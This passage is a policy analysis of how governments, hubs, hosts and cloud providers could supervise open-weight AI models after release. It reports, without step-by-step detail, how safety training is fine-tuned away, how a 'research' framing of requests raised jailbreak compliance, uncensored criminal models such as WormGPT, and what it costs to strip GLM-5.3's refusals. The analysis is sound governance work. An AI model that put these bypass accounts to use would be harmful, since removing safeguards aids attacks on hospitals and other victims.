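| The developer's next version | The Commission can demand better safeguards before Europeans get it |
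| Copies and altered versions that other people have uploaded | They stay online unless the uploader or the hub removes them |
| Copies on private machines | No effect |

The order would reduce the number of people who come across the model by accident, and ordinary businesses would avoid a product that a regulator had condemned. The developer might also take more care with its next release. These effects all depend on people wanting to obey the law or protect their reputation.

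The altered versions would be much harder to deal with. A family of models as popular as Qwen gains about 200 derivatives a day on Hugging Face, or 18,000 in three months. Most people who publish them don't meet the one-third threshold for being providers, so the Commission couldn't simply send each of them the same order. The developer couldn't recall the altered versions by changing its licence either, because a free licence generally can't be revoked for people who keep to its terms.

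An order under the Act also applies only to the EU market. A gang outside the EU could still download the model and use it against a hospital in Spain. The people who lost access would mostly be law-abiding Europeans, including security staff who might want to use the model to test their own networks.

Some businesses already see downloaded weights as protection against this kind of order. Cornelißen advises companies that rely on a closed model to plan for its withdrawal from the EU, and suggests a second provider or a model on their own machines as a fallback.

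The Commission would achieve much more by acting before release. Once a developer had notified it of a systemic-risk model, the two could agree on binding commitments, such as giving the AI Office a month to study the test results before the weights were released. But this works only if the developer notifies the Commission and is willing to negotiate. If a developer stayed below the threshold or ignored the Act, the Office would first notice it on the day it published the weights.

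### What China's own rules mean for future releases

The Chinese government, unlike the EU, can stop a Chinese developer from publishing a model. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government hasn't yet decided how to balance openness against control.

In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called on countries to encourage open source, which some observers took as a firm commitment to open weights. Webster points out that Xi then turned to risk, security and keeping AI controllable, and closed by calling for better protection against losing control of it. Chinese policy has long given development and security equal emphasis, so the speech is compatible with more open releases or with a ban on the most dangerous ones.

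China has reasons to let releases continue. Open models bring Chinese technology into workplaces around the world and may lead customers to Chinese cloud services. They help start-ups attract investors and staff. They also suit companies with too few chips to serve every user, since other people supply the hardware.

Webster doubts that fear of political dissent would change this, because the government already monitors the internet closely and the most capable models need expensive machines. A cyber threat to China's own interests seems more likely to change it. Mark Witzke, a researcher at the University of California San Diego quoted in Shen (2026), thinks China may come to see the most capable models as too dangerous to release openly.

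GLM-5.3 was an early test of this. Z.ai had just delayed publishing the weights because of the model's hacking ability, but it released them eight days after Webster's article appeared. Beijing did not prevent the release, whatever it thought of the risk.

On 16 October 2026, China proposed a more formal check, in the form of export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas, but would not cover giving foreigners access to them through a website or app. It would exempt technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and offer a simplified licence for open-source exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that exporters must register the listed technologies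 in advance until the final list takes effect.

The exemption covers models that are already public, such as GLM-5.3. A developer might still need a licence to release a restricted model for the first time, even if the process is simple, because the model isn't public until then. That would let Chinese officials refuse before any copies exist. The commerce ministry has said that most AI technology will remain freely exportable and that one aim is to prevent misuse, so refusals may be rare.

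Chinese officials would also decide based on China's interests. They might block a model that threatened Chinese banks but allow one that mainly threatened European hospitals. An understanding with Beijing about testing before release could do more for Europe than a fine that a Chinese developer can ignore. Uuk reports that Virkkunen is seeking international rules through the G7, as well as through the G20 and the UN, which both include China.

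## Whether open release adds to the danger

A gap in supervision matters only if it allows harm that would not otherwise happen. If a criminal could do the same damage with a closed model, a search engine or ordinary software, then supervising a developer in Beijing would prevent very little, and all five premises could fail without making anyone less safe.

### What marginal risk measures

The marginal risk of a release is the harm it adds beyond what closed models, other open models and ordinary tools already allow:

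marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out this way of judging open models as a six-step method in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Some of them had recommended it in an earlier policy brief, according to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024). An analyst first describes the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources, then works out how much of this harm already happens without open models and how people defend against it. The last three steps are to examine the evidence of what harm open models add, assess how hard it would be to defend against that added harm, and state the assumptions behind the analysis.

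Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, against these steps and found six incomplete. On their own, those six couldn't show that open models had increased the danger, though being incomplete didn't make them wrong.

Whether open release adds to the danger depends heavily on what it is compared with. An open model that writes phishing emails adds some danger compared with a word processor, but very little compared with a free closed chatbot that writes equally good ones. In assessing gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues gave more weight to comparisons with existing models than OpenAI had for earlier releases, because the company could do so little once the weights were public. Casper and colleagues still consider it unclear how much risk open-weight models add to that of closed ones.

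Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the method covers only risks that somebody has already thought of. It also doesn't weigh harm against benefits, so a release with some marginal risk could still be worthwhile.

People who think open release adds little danger usually make four claims: closed models can be misused too, attackers rarely lack information, defenders also benefit from open models, and restrictions cause harm of their own.

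### Misuse of closed models

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten examples through OpenAI's own service, for less than $0.20. They also succeeded with Meta's open-weight Llama 2. Gomes concludes that restricting the distribution of weights closes one route to the problem but leaves the underlying weakness in place.

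Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, also found weaknesses in both open-weight and closed models. His team asked 23 open-weight and four closed models for help with terrorism, and he reported the results in the counter-terrorism journal CTC Sentinel (2026). The two safest were Anthropic's Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi. When the team changed only the stated purpose of a request, from openly harmful to research, the share of requests that the models met rose from 17% to 42%.

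However, two of the open-weight models in the test, whose safety training other people had removed, complied with 89% and 100% of requests. The developer of a closed model can also act against someone who gets past its safeguards. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes how the company banned accounts that seemed to belong to Russian-speaking criminal groups, which were using ChatGPT to help develop malware. The groups may have got useful help before the ban, but they then had to find another supplier, which they would not have needed to do if they had been using a downloaded model.

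The first claim is true, and it means the marginal risk of open release is lower, though not zero. But it depends on how well closed developers police their services at a given time. If they get better at stopping misuse, the marginal risk of an equally capable open-weight model goes up, even though that model hasn't changed.

### Whether attackers lack information

Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from early 2024 in which language models did not significantly improve people's access to information for a biological attack, compared with the internet. They add that information may not be a major barrier to such attacks. If it isn't, governments would do better to restrict later steps, such as obtaining the materials.

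Those studies tested much weaker models than today's. Advice on why an experiment failed is also harder to look up than a fact. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) recounts OpenAI's results on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and the leading models came within five points of the company's estimate for human experts. But the test used written answers, so a good score doesn't show that a novice could follow the advice in a laboratory.

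Hadley tested the claim about search engines. His team had an AI agent run web searches equivalent to each prompt, collected what a competent person could find in a similar time, and graded how much the model's answer added. Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond the search results. Since the models included closed ones, this is better evidence of what AI adds to the internet than of what open release adds to closed AI. Hadley also thinks the debate focuses too much on single dangerous facts, because someone drifting towards violence may get more from a model that advises and encourages them over many conversations.

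The claim is weakest for hacking. A model such as GLM-5.3 can write a working exploit itself, so its user gets labour and skill as well as information.

### What defenders gain

An organisation can use an open-weight model to look for flaws in its own software. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026), a guide that Z.ai wrote with the social enterprise Concordia AI, lists this as a benefit of open release, along with making defenders less dependent on a few closed providers. Such dependence caused trouble for Hugging Face when American models refused to analyse the code from a break-in at the company.

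AI is clearly helping defenders find software flaws. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in November 2026 that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month. But defenders can use closed models for much of this work, so only part of the gain counts in favour of open release.

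Attackers may also gain more than defenders. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, expects AI to favour attackers in the short term because autonomous defensive systems aren't mature enough to rely on. The NCSC still advises organisations on how to protect themselves in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, but warns in *One does not simply defend agentically* that defenders can't use AI in the same way attackers can. One likely reason is that an attacker loses little when an AI agent makes a mistake, whereas a mistake by an agent on a hospital's live network could shut down the hospital's equipment.

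In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that using open models to find software flaws posed a low marginal risk. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that AI wouldn't dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. An open release gives attackers and defenders the same tool on the same day, so the first assumption weakens as open-weight models approach the frontier.

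The defensive benefit also varies with the harm. A company can use a better hacking model to check its own network, but a better image generator doesn't help someone whose face appears in a fake photograph.

### What restriction would cost

Most countries can't train a leading model. Gomes cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China about 15%, and that only 30 countries have public cloud regions with the necessary chips. Open weights let everyone else adapt a model locally. If governments cut off the supply of open weights without offering an alternative, Gomes expects people to depend more on foreign services or move to unsupervised suppliers.

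The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* says that developers choose Chinese open-weight models partly because American releases are too irregular to plan around, and that the Chinese models are far easier to jailbreak. It therefore recommends that American companies publish capable weights on a predictable schedule, after independent risk tests.

The concentration of power is a reason to accept some marginal risk from open release, but it doesn't show that the risk is low.

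The prediction about unsupervised suppliers is relevant to the risk, but the evidence for it is indirect. Gomes mentions a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that staff were using prohibited public AI tools. These cases show that people evade restrictions they find inconvenient, but not what they do when a developer withholds a model's weights.

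The prediction also fits law-abiding users better than criminals. A business might switch from a Chinese model to a safer American one, while someone planning a crime would keep whichever is easiest to misuse. A rule that restricted only the few most dangerous models would not affect the smaller ones that, according to Gomes, countries with ordinary servers can run. The argument is much stronger against restrictions that only one country imposes, since people there could still download an equally capable model from abroad.

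### How small additions build up

The opposing argument is that an open release can't be undone, whereas a developer that wrongly withholds a model can still publish it later. Waiting delays the benefits, but it also gives defenders longer to prepare and gives the developer time to discover a danger it had missed.

The permanence of open release has led people to opposite conclusions about marginal risk. OpenAI gave more weight to comparisons with existing models because of it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues for giving them less, since a provider can withdraw a closed model but not an open one if the comparison turns out to be wrong. The paper calls it "a slippery slope" to make each open release depend on a comparison with the previous one. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) similarly warns of a "boiling frog" problem, in which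 many slight increases in risk add up to an unacceptable danger.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a score from 0 to 100 measures how much a model helps an unskilled attacker, and a government considers anything above 50 unacceptable. The best open-weight model scores 30. Developers may publish a new model if it scores no more than 5 points above the best already available.

| Release | Score | Increase over the last release | Increase over the starting point |
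|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30 | – | – |
| First | 35 | 5 | 5 |
| Second | 40 | 5 | 10 |
| Third | 45 | 5 | 15 |
| Fourth | 50 | 5 | 20 |
| Fifth | 55 | 5 | 25 |

Every release passes the test, but the fifth is over the government's limit. If a new model came out every two months, about the gap between Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, it would take ten months to exceed the limit.

Something similar may already be happening. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel say OpenAI judged gpt-oss against a "moving target" by comparing it with existing models. They note that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks, without presenting comparable tests. Each of those releases then became part of the baseline for the next.

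A fixed limit would stop small increases in danger from adding up indefinitely, though it would need revising as defences change. Tse and colleagues point out that the same model could be too dangerous for one society and tolerable for a better-protected one. They propose red lines that no release may cross, and want developers to review periodically whether small increases have added up. But they recommend only light measures for a model well below the closed frontier. Because the frontier keeps moving, a model that qualifies for those measures next year could be more dangerous than anything available now, and only the red lines could block its release.

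If three companies plan to publish equally dangerous models in the same month, each can truthfully say that its own release adds almost no risk, because the other two will publish anyway. But if all three held back, the capability would stay out of public hands. A regulator with influence over all three should therefore judge the releases together. A regulator that can restrain Mistral but not Z.ai has less to gain from acting alone.

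### Why verified cases are scarce

Williams and colleagues found few verified cases of harm from modified models in 2025, so there was little recorded misuse to help settle the argument. To verify a case, an investigator has to identify the model, establish that someone altered it, and show that the alteration made a difference. Even then, the attacker might have succeeded just as well by other means.

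The first step often fails, because malware usually contains no sign of which model helped to write it. Other evidence is anecdotal. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) mentions that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" AI. The claim may be true or a boast.

Known cases of misuse probably make closed models look worse relative to open ones, because OpenAI can find criminals among its customers and publish a report about them, which the developer of a downloaded model can't do. Hadley's organisation has counted more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI gave practical help, linked to more than 70 deaths, but that count covers AI tools generally and doesn't measure what open release added.

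*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan et al., 2025) says that the absence of catastrophic misuse so far isn't evidence of safety. That is too strong as a general rule, because years without harm should be somewhat reassuring for kinds of harm that would be common and easy to notice.

### Intimate-image abuse

The evidence that open release adds danger is clearest for fake sexual images of real people. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable in 2024, although people had long used Photoshop to make such images and an earlier Telegram bot had produced over 100,000 sexualised images of women. With open image models, people could fine-tune a generator on one particular person. Once somebody shares the altered model, others need no skill to use it.

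The usual arguments that open release adds little risk don't work well for deepfake images. A developer that keeps its model closed can block requests for them, and victims gain nothing from having the model themselves. However, it is often unclear whether a particular deepfake came from a modified model.

Supervising frontier developers would do little about this harm. Kapoor and colleagues report that many well-known image models can run on a phone or laptop, so the abuse doesn't depend on the most capable systems.

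### Cybercrime

Criminals have used altered open-weight models since at least 2023. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes WormGPT, which its creator advertised on criminal forums that July as an uncensored alternative to mainstream models. It was reportedly a fine-tuned version of GPT-J, a small open model, and the creator claimed to have trained it on data about malware. The OECD's *Mainstream AI Models Hijacked for Cybercrime via WormGPT Variants* (2025) lists later products with the same name and classifies the harm as already occurring. Cisco Talos' *Cybercriminal abuse of large language models* reports that WhiteRabbitNeo, an uncensored model aimed at security teams, is also popular with criminals.

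More people have the means than these cases suggest. Vicens reports in *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn* that the security companies SentinelOne and Censys studied thousands of servers running open models and found hundreds of instances with the safeguards removed. The study lasted 293 days, according to Aaj TV, which carried the same story. The study measured opportunities for crime, not how many crimes people committed.

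Other evidence suggests that criminals still depended heavily on closed models in early 2026. According to Transmit Security, Google found in February that some products sold as custom criminal models were wrappers around commercial services, and that attackers often struggled to build capable models themselves. A few months later, Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* said that open-weight models could help expert users but couldn't yet run a whole attack campaign unaided.

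The newest evidence is more worrying. On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. According to Martin, it attributed the attacks' low cost largely to widely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers provide illicit access to models running on someone else's service. Because the agency named the two together, we can't tell from its statement how many of the attacks would have happened without open models.

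The NCSC also said that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability, and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. This fits the view that open models add little danger, but only if danger is judged by what an attacker can do. The tools also made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, so open models may add danger by increasing the number of attacks. At the prices AISI recorded in July, $1,000 would pay for 11 full runs on its simulated network with a Claude Opus model, 21 with GLM-5.2 or 840 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model is less capable, but a criminal looking for one badly protected company among hundreds may not need a better one.

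For the most advanced hacking, open release probably gives some attackers a new capability. GLM-5.3 produced working exploits almost as often as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from the general public, so an ordinary criminal couldn't have used Mythos instead. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk to be low in 2024, but that shouldn't reassure anyone about the models of late 2026. Their judgement covered only the discovery of software flaws, and at the time they knew of no evidence that attackers had succeeded in automating it with open models.

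### Biological weapons

Past incidents are a poor guide to the risk from biological weapons because attacks are so rare. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that an open release doubled the yearly chance of a major attack from 0.1% to 0.2%. The chance of ten years without one would fall only from 99% to 98%. A decade without an attack would therefore provide almost no evidence about whether the release had doubled the risk.

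Estimates of the added danger therefore rest on tests and on reasoning about what an attacker lacks. An attacker with excellent advice from a model would still need materials, equipment and practical skill, so any one release may well add little risk. But if lack of advice is what holds some attackers back, the difference in risk between closed and open models could be large. In SaferAI's tests, the closed model Claude Opus 4.7 refused dangerous requests very consistently, while the open-weight GLM-5.2 refused none. Slow vaccine development also limits what defenders can gain.

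The possible damage is so great that even a small increase in its probability could outweigh the benefits of publishing a particular model. Comparing each release with the last is most hazardous here, because nobody would see the danger grow from one release to the next. Supervising a few developers could help with this risk, at least, because the most useful advice would probably come from the most capable models, which only about ten organisations publish. A regulator able to examine those models before release could hold each to the same fixed limit, whatever other developers had already published.

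## Supervising hosts, cloud providers and other points after release

Only about ten organisations publish the most capable open weights, but no single regulator can reach all of them, and nobody can test a modification that doesn't exist yet. After release, other companies handle the model: hubs store the file, hosting services run it, and cloud providers rent out the machines on which people alter it. Supervision could target any of these companies, the modifiers, or the other things an attacker needs besides a model.

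### Three approaches to modified models

Williams and colleagues describe three approaches a government could take. It could regulate the modifiers, require original developers to limit the risks from modification, or clarify existing law or issue guidance without passing new rules.

Regulating modifiers would let a regulator act directly against someone who makes a model dangerous. Even a light duty, such as registration, would reveal who modifies models and how, which nobody knows at present. But there are thousands of modifiers, and many lack the expertise or the knowledge of the original model needed to assess risks well.

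Regulating original developers keeps the number of supervised companies small. These developers could screen customers before letting them fine-tune, block risky kinds of fine-tuning, leave a safety margin for later improvements, and tell modifiers which changes are dangerous. Several developers of closed models already do some of this. Williams and colleagues warn that developers might respond to such duties by banning modification altogether or monitoring customers intrusively. They also accept that many of the duties would be impractical for open models. Screening and blocking depend on controlling access to the model, so only the safety margin and warnings would still work once the weights were public.

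The third approach relies partly on tort law, under which people can sue someone whose carelessness has harmed them. This spares lawmakers from having to predict the danger. It may also suit modifiers who work in one field, because they can foresee the risks there more easily. A firm that trained a model on biology papers, for example, would struggle to argue that it hadn't considered pathogens. But the victim has to prove both carelessness and causation, usually with little information about how the model was made or used. A government could make this easier by presuming that the modifier was responsible. Even then, the victim would have to find the modifier, and compensation would do little to repair the harm from a catastrophe.

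Williams and colleagues recommend that governments issue voluntary guidance now, and that any law on original developers require them to consider how others might modify their models. Governments would impose duties on modifiers later, if at all. Under the guidance, modifiers should choose models with proper documentation and a way to report incidents, and test a model if they suspect a change has made it more dangerous. Original developers would supply suitable tests and label their versions clearly.

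Guidance like this would cost very little, but it would mainly help companies that weaken a model's refusals by accident. Williams and colleagues leave the question of whether to regulate hubs and hosting services to later research.

### Deciding in stages how far to open a model

A developer can also open a model gradually. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of openness that depend on how safe the developer has shown the model to be. For example, a developer might first offer the model through its own service, then give the weights to vetted researchers, and publish them only if the model seemed acceptably safe even with its refusals removed.

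The decision to publish a model's weights involves the fewest organisations and is the last chance to keep a capability out of public hands. If the developer delays or withholds the weights, legitimate users also have to wait or go without. The main weakness is that each developer decides only for its own model, and there is no common standard for these decisions. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can publish, after minimal evaluation, a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

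Some developers already release models in stages. The EU's Code of Practice suggests withholding weights at first, and Z.ai briefly withheld those of GLM-5.3. In the United States, an executive order of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary process for companies and the government to cooperate on releasing frontier models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Later that month, one developer gave its new models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government.

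By October, this had become something close to a licensing system, as the title of Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions* suggests. The government hadn't published the framework, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered. Tech Policy Press's *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but that their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level.

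A US licensing requirement for publishing weights could face a constitutional challenge. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. The ruling may not extend to weights, which are billions of numbers that nobody can read the way people read source code. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system regardless.

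### What an export order can stop

The American government has shown that it can stop a closed model quickly. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company couldn't separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

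Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government appeared worried about a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method had revealed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

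On 26 June, the department let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls nearly three weeks after the order. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) takes the reversal as a sign that such restrictions are hard to sustain while similar capabilities are available elsewhere. But the order did stop all use of both models for a time, and Anthropic agreed to more safeguards to get it lifted.

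The same letter would have had much less effect on an American company that had already published its weights. Like an EU withdrawal order, it could have made the company close its own service and download page, but it could not have disabled copies that others had already downloaded. A letter to Z.ai would have had no obvious force. Z.ai was already on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed companies, when it released GLM-5.3.

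Even for closed models, the legal basis for the June order is uncertain. According to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, the weights of such models typically stay on American servers, and only access crosses borders. Mayer Brown notes that official opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests it may not have that power yet. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has asked a court to cancel the order.

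In January 2025, the United States created an export category for the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) explains that the category excluded any model that had been "published". In effect, a developer could remove its weights from the category by releasing them publicly. The government never enforced the category and abolished it in November 2026.

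A stricter rule could require developers to get a licence before publishing weights. An article in Just Security objects that developers would then have to check the identity of everyone who wanted the weights, which would end open access. It also argues that export controls do little about domestic misuse. Developers could also publish from other countries unless those countries adopted similar rules. SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms control, finds it open to interpretation how existing international export control standards apply to AI models.

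Khawam (2026) concludes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after developers lose control of their weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Computing power is the most plausible one left because chips, unlike weights, are physical and expensive to copy. The American government tightened its controls on computing power in November.

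### Model hubs

Two hubs, Hugging Face and ModelScope, distribute a large share of the world's open-weight models. A hub can delete a model, hide it from search results, or make people log in and accept conditions before they download it. In 2022, for example, Hugging Face disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from an abusive internet forum.

A hub may have a stronger legal position than the original developer. Chae and colleagues found that 61.4% of the 500 most-downloaded models had permissive open-source licences, which leave little room for restrictions on use. American courts are also reluctant to enforce terms that a person could have missed while using a product. But anyone who uploads a model to a hub needs an account and must accept the hub's terms to get one. The hub can therefore remove a model that breaks the hub's rules, even if the developer's licence allows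 the modification.

Deciding what to remove is harder. An altered model designed to produce child sexual abuse material is an easy case. A general model without refusals could be useful to a criminal, a novelist or a security researcher. Perplexity altered DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions that the Chinese version avoided for political reasons, and a ban on every "uncensored" model would have covered that version too.

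Hubs could test new uploads automatically, but with 2,500 new models a day, a test that wrongly flagged 2% of harmless ones would produce about 50 false alarms daily. It would be more practical to test the altered models that people download most. Since 1.5% of repositories account for nearly all downloads, this would cover most casual users. A determined person could still get an altered model from a smaller site or a private file-sharing link.

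A record of which model derives from which would help honest modifiers. In the family tree of IBM's Granite 3.1, two early fine-tunes had 128 descendants. If somebody found that one of the two no longer refused harmful requests, a complete record would let the hub warn everyone who had built on it. At present, modifiers mostly declare a model's parent themselves. Chae and colleagues found that 498 of the 500 models had some kind of model card, but that developers rarely disclosed in a standard way which other models had influenced theirs, for example through distillation. They propose a standard safety card that would include this information.

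Besides relying on uploaders to declare a model's parent, hubs can often identify it by using software to compare the files, because light fine-tuning leaves most weights close to their original values. This comparison wouldn't work for distillation, because the new model needn't share any weights with the old one.

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires companies that store content for others, including model hubs, to let people report illegal material and to deal with the reports. But they have no general duty to search for it, and a model without refusals isn't clearly illegal. The AI Act doesn't require hubs to check the models people upload either.

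### Companies that run open models for others

The Manhattan Institute lists Amazon, Microsoft, Together AI and Fireworks among the companies that run open-weight models for customers. Such hosts outnumber hubs, but there are far fewer of them than modifiers.

A host can do much of what a closed model's developer does. It sees each request and answer, so it can filter them, look for signs of an attack and close an account. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, notes that fine-tuning can remove safeguards inside a model but not necessarily the controls on the platform that runs it. A host could therefore offer a version of GLM-5.3 without refusals and still block requests for help attacking a hospital.

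Ansari examined twenty ways to supervise models while they are in use and rated how ready each one was, using evidence from four large providers. The basic technology for fifteen of them is already in commercial use. This is encouraging, but it is little evidence of how well the technology would work as regulation, because Ansari assumed a cooperative host and a user of low or medium ability. None of the twenty was adequate against a highly capable state-level host that wanted to evade it.

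Supervising hosts would also catch capability gains that training thresholds miss. A model can get better results without further training by working on a problem for longer or making many attempts. Ansari gives the example of a capability that would normally take 10^26 training operations but might need only 10^24 if the model used more computation while running. A host can see when a customer makes thousands of attempts at one task.

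Legitimate users lose some privacy when a host inspects every request for misuse, because the host has to read some of their data. Filters also make mistakes, and a strictly filtered host might refuse legitimate security work, as American commercial models did after the break-in at Hugging Face.

No general law seems to require hosts to monitor the models they run. Under the AI Act, a host doesn't become a model's provider just by running it. The American debate has mostly been about where models come from. A September 2026 article in Lawfare mentions a proposal to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said sanctions were "on the table". Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models.

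Making hosts liable based on a model's country of origin would be a crude safety measure. It would penalise a host that ran a Chinese model with excellent filters, but not one that ran an American model without any. Customers could also move to a foreign host. A duty to screen for serious misuse, whatever the model's origin, would address the danger more directly, though it would still lead some criminals to rent bare machines and run the model themselves.

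### Cloud providers that check their customers

A cloud provider that rents out bare machines usually knows less than a host. It can see who is paying, how many chips they use and for how long, but may not know which model they are running. So supervision here depends on checking customers' identities and looking for unusually large jobs. Ansari describes proposals for cloud providers to keep records, verify what customers report and cut off those who break the rules, much as banks do to prevent money laundering.

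These checks work better for training models than for using them. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips for weeks, and few customers do it. People who run or lightly modify a model look like millions of other customers.

In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls for the Commerce Department, issued the *AI Diffusion Rule*. It required cloud providers to ask certain foreign customers training very large models whether they planned to export the models. The bureau announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule. In November 2026, it removed most of the rule and introduced new controls on remote access to advanced chips.

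A new rule is meant to stop companies from getting round limits on chip exports by renting the same chips in a third country, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. Their subsidiaries count too. Data centres that already serve them have 90 days to get a licence.

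Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a total processing performance of 12 million. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its score is

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800,

and the threshold is equivalent to about 760 of these chips.

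Training the model in the earlier worked example, which took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, would need about 1.85 million chip-hours at half of peak speed, or just over 100 days on 760 chips. A Chinese developer that stayed below the threshold could still train such a model, but slowly, and it would struggle to train a much larger one. Removing GLM-5.3's refusals takes about 400 chip-hours, which 17 chips, about 2% of the threshold, can provide in a day.

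The rule could therefore lengthen the capability lag by slowing the companies that train open-weight models, but it isn't designed to catch people who modify them. It also covers only customers linked to particular countries, so an American or European criminal could rent any number of chips without triggering it. A Chinese company might avoid it by renting smaller amounts from several unconnected data centres, or by using chips outside the rule. Lowering the threshold to 17 chips would cover a huge number of ordinary businesses and researchers, and the provider would learn very little about which of them was dangerous.

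### Synthetic DNA and other physical inputs

Someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs materials as well as advice. These may include synthetic DNA, which specialised companies make to order. A company can compare each ordered sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and ask a customer who orders something dangerous for proof of a legitimate purpose. This check works the same way whether the customer got advice from an altered open-weight model, a closed one or a textbook.

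Screening orders for synthetic DNA is one of the few controls that still work against a capable criminal with a private copy of a model. There are far fewer DNA suppliers than people who can download a file. Most customers would notice little, though researchers who study dangerous pathogens face extra paperwork and delay. A criminal could avoid screening by ordering from a supplier that doesn't screen or by using a machine that lets a laboratory make its own DNA. Screening also depends on recognising a sequence as dangerous, which may become harder as AI gets better at designing new ones.

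Much of this screening has been voluntary. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009, agree to check orders and customers. In 2024 the White House published a framework under which federally funded researchers were to buy only from suppliers that screen. An executive order in May 2025 required officials to revise or replace the framework. A law requiring every supplier to screen would close the gap left by voluntary screening, regardless of who trained the model.

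Hacking has no equivalent input. An attacker needs a computer and an internet connection, and nobody can screen the sale of those for criminal intent.

### Using the lag to strengthen defences

For hacking, the closest substitute is to fix the targets before the attackers' tools improve. If defenders get access to a closed model h months before its public release, and an equally capable open-weight model comes out L months after it, the defenders have h + L months to find flaws, repair them and install the repairs.

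Suppose open-weight models match a closed model five months after its release. Defenders need one month to find the flaws in an important program, its owner needs two months to repair them, and hospitals take three months to install the new version. That adds up to six months, so the hospitals will be exposed for one month. If defenders get the closed model two months before its release, the hospitals will finish a month early. Cutting the installation time from three months to one would have the same effect, and would also help against every other attacker.

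Regulators can influence most of these numbers. They can arrange early access for defenders, as happened in part when Mythos 5 returned first to American organisations that run and protect critical infrastructure. They can also press software makers and operators to work faster. The EU's NIS2 directive already requires organisations in sectors such as energy and health to manage their cyber risks, whatever tools attackers use.

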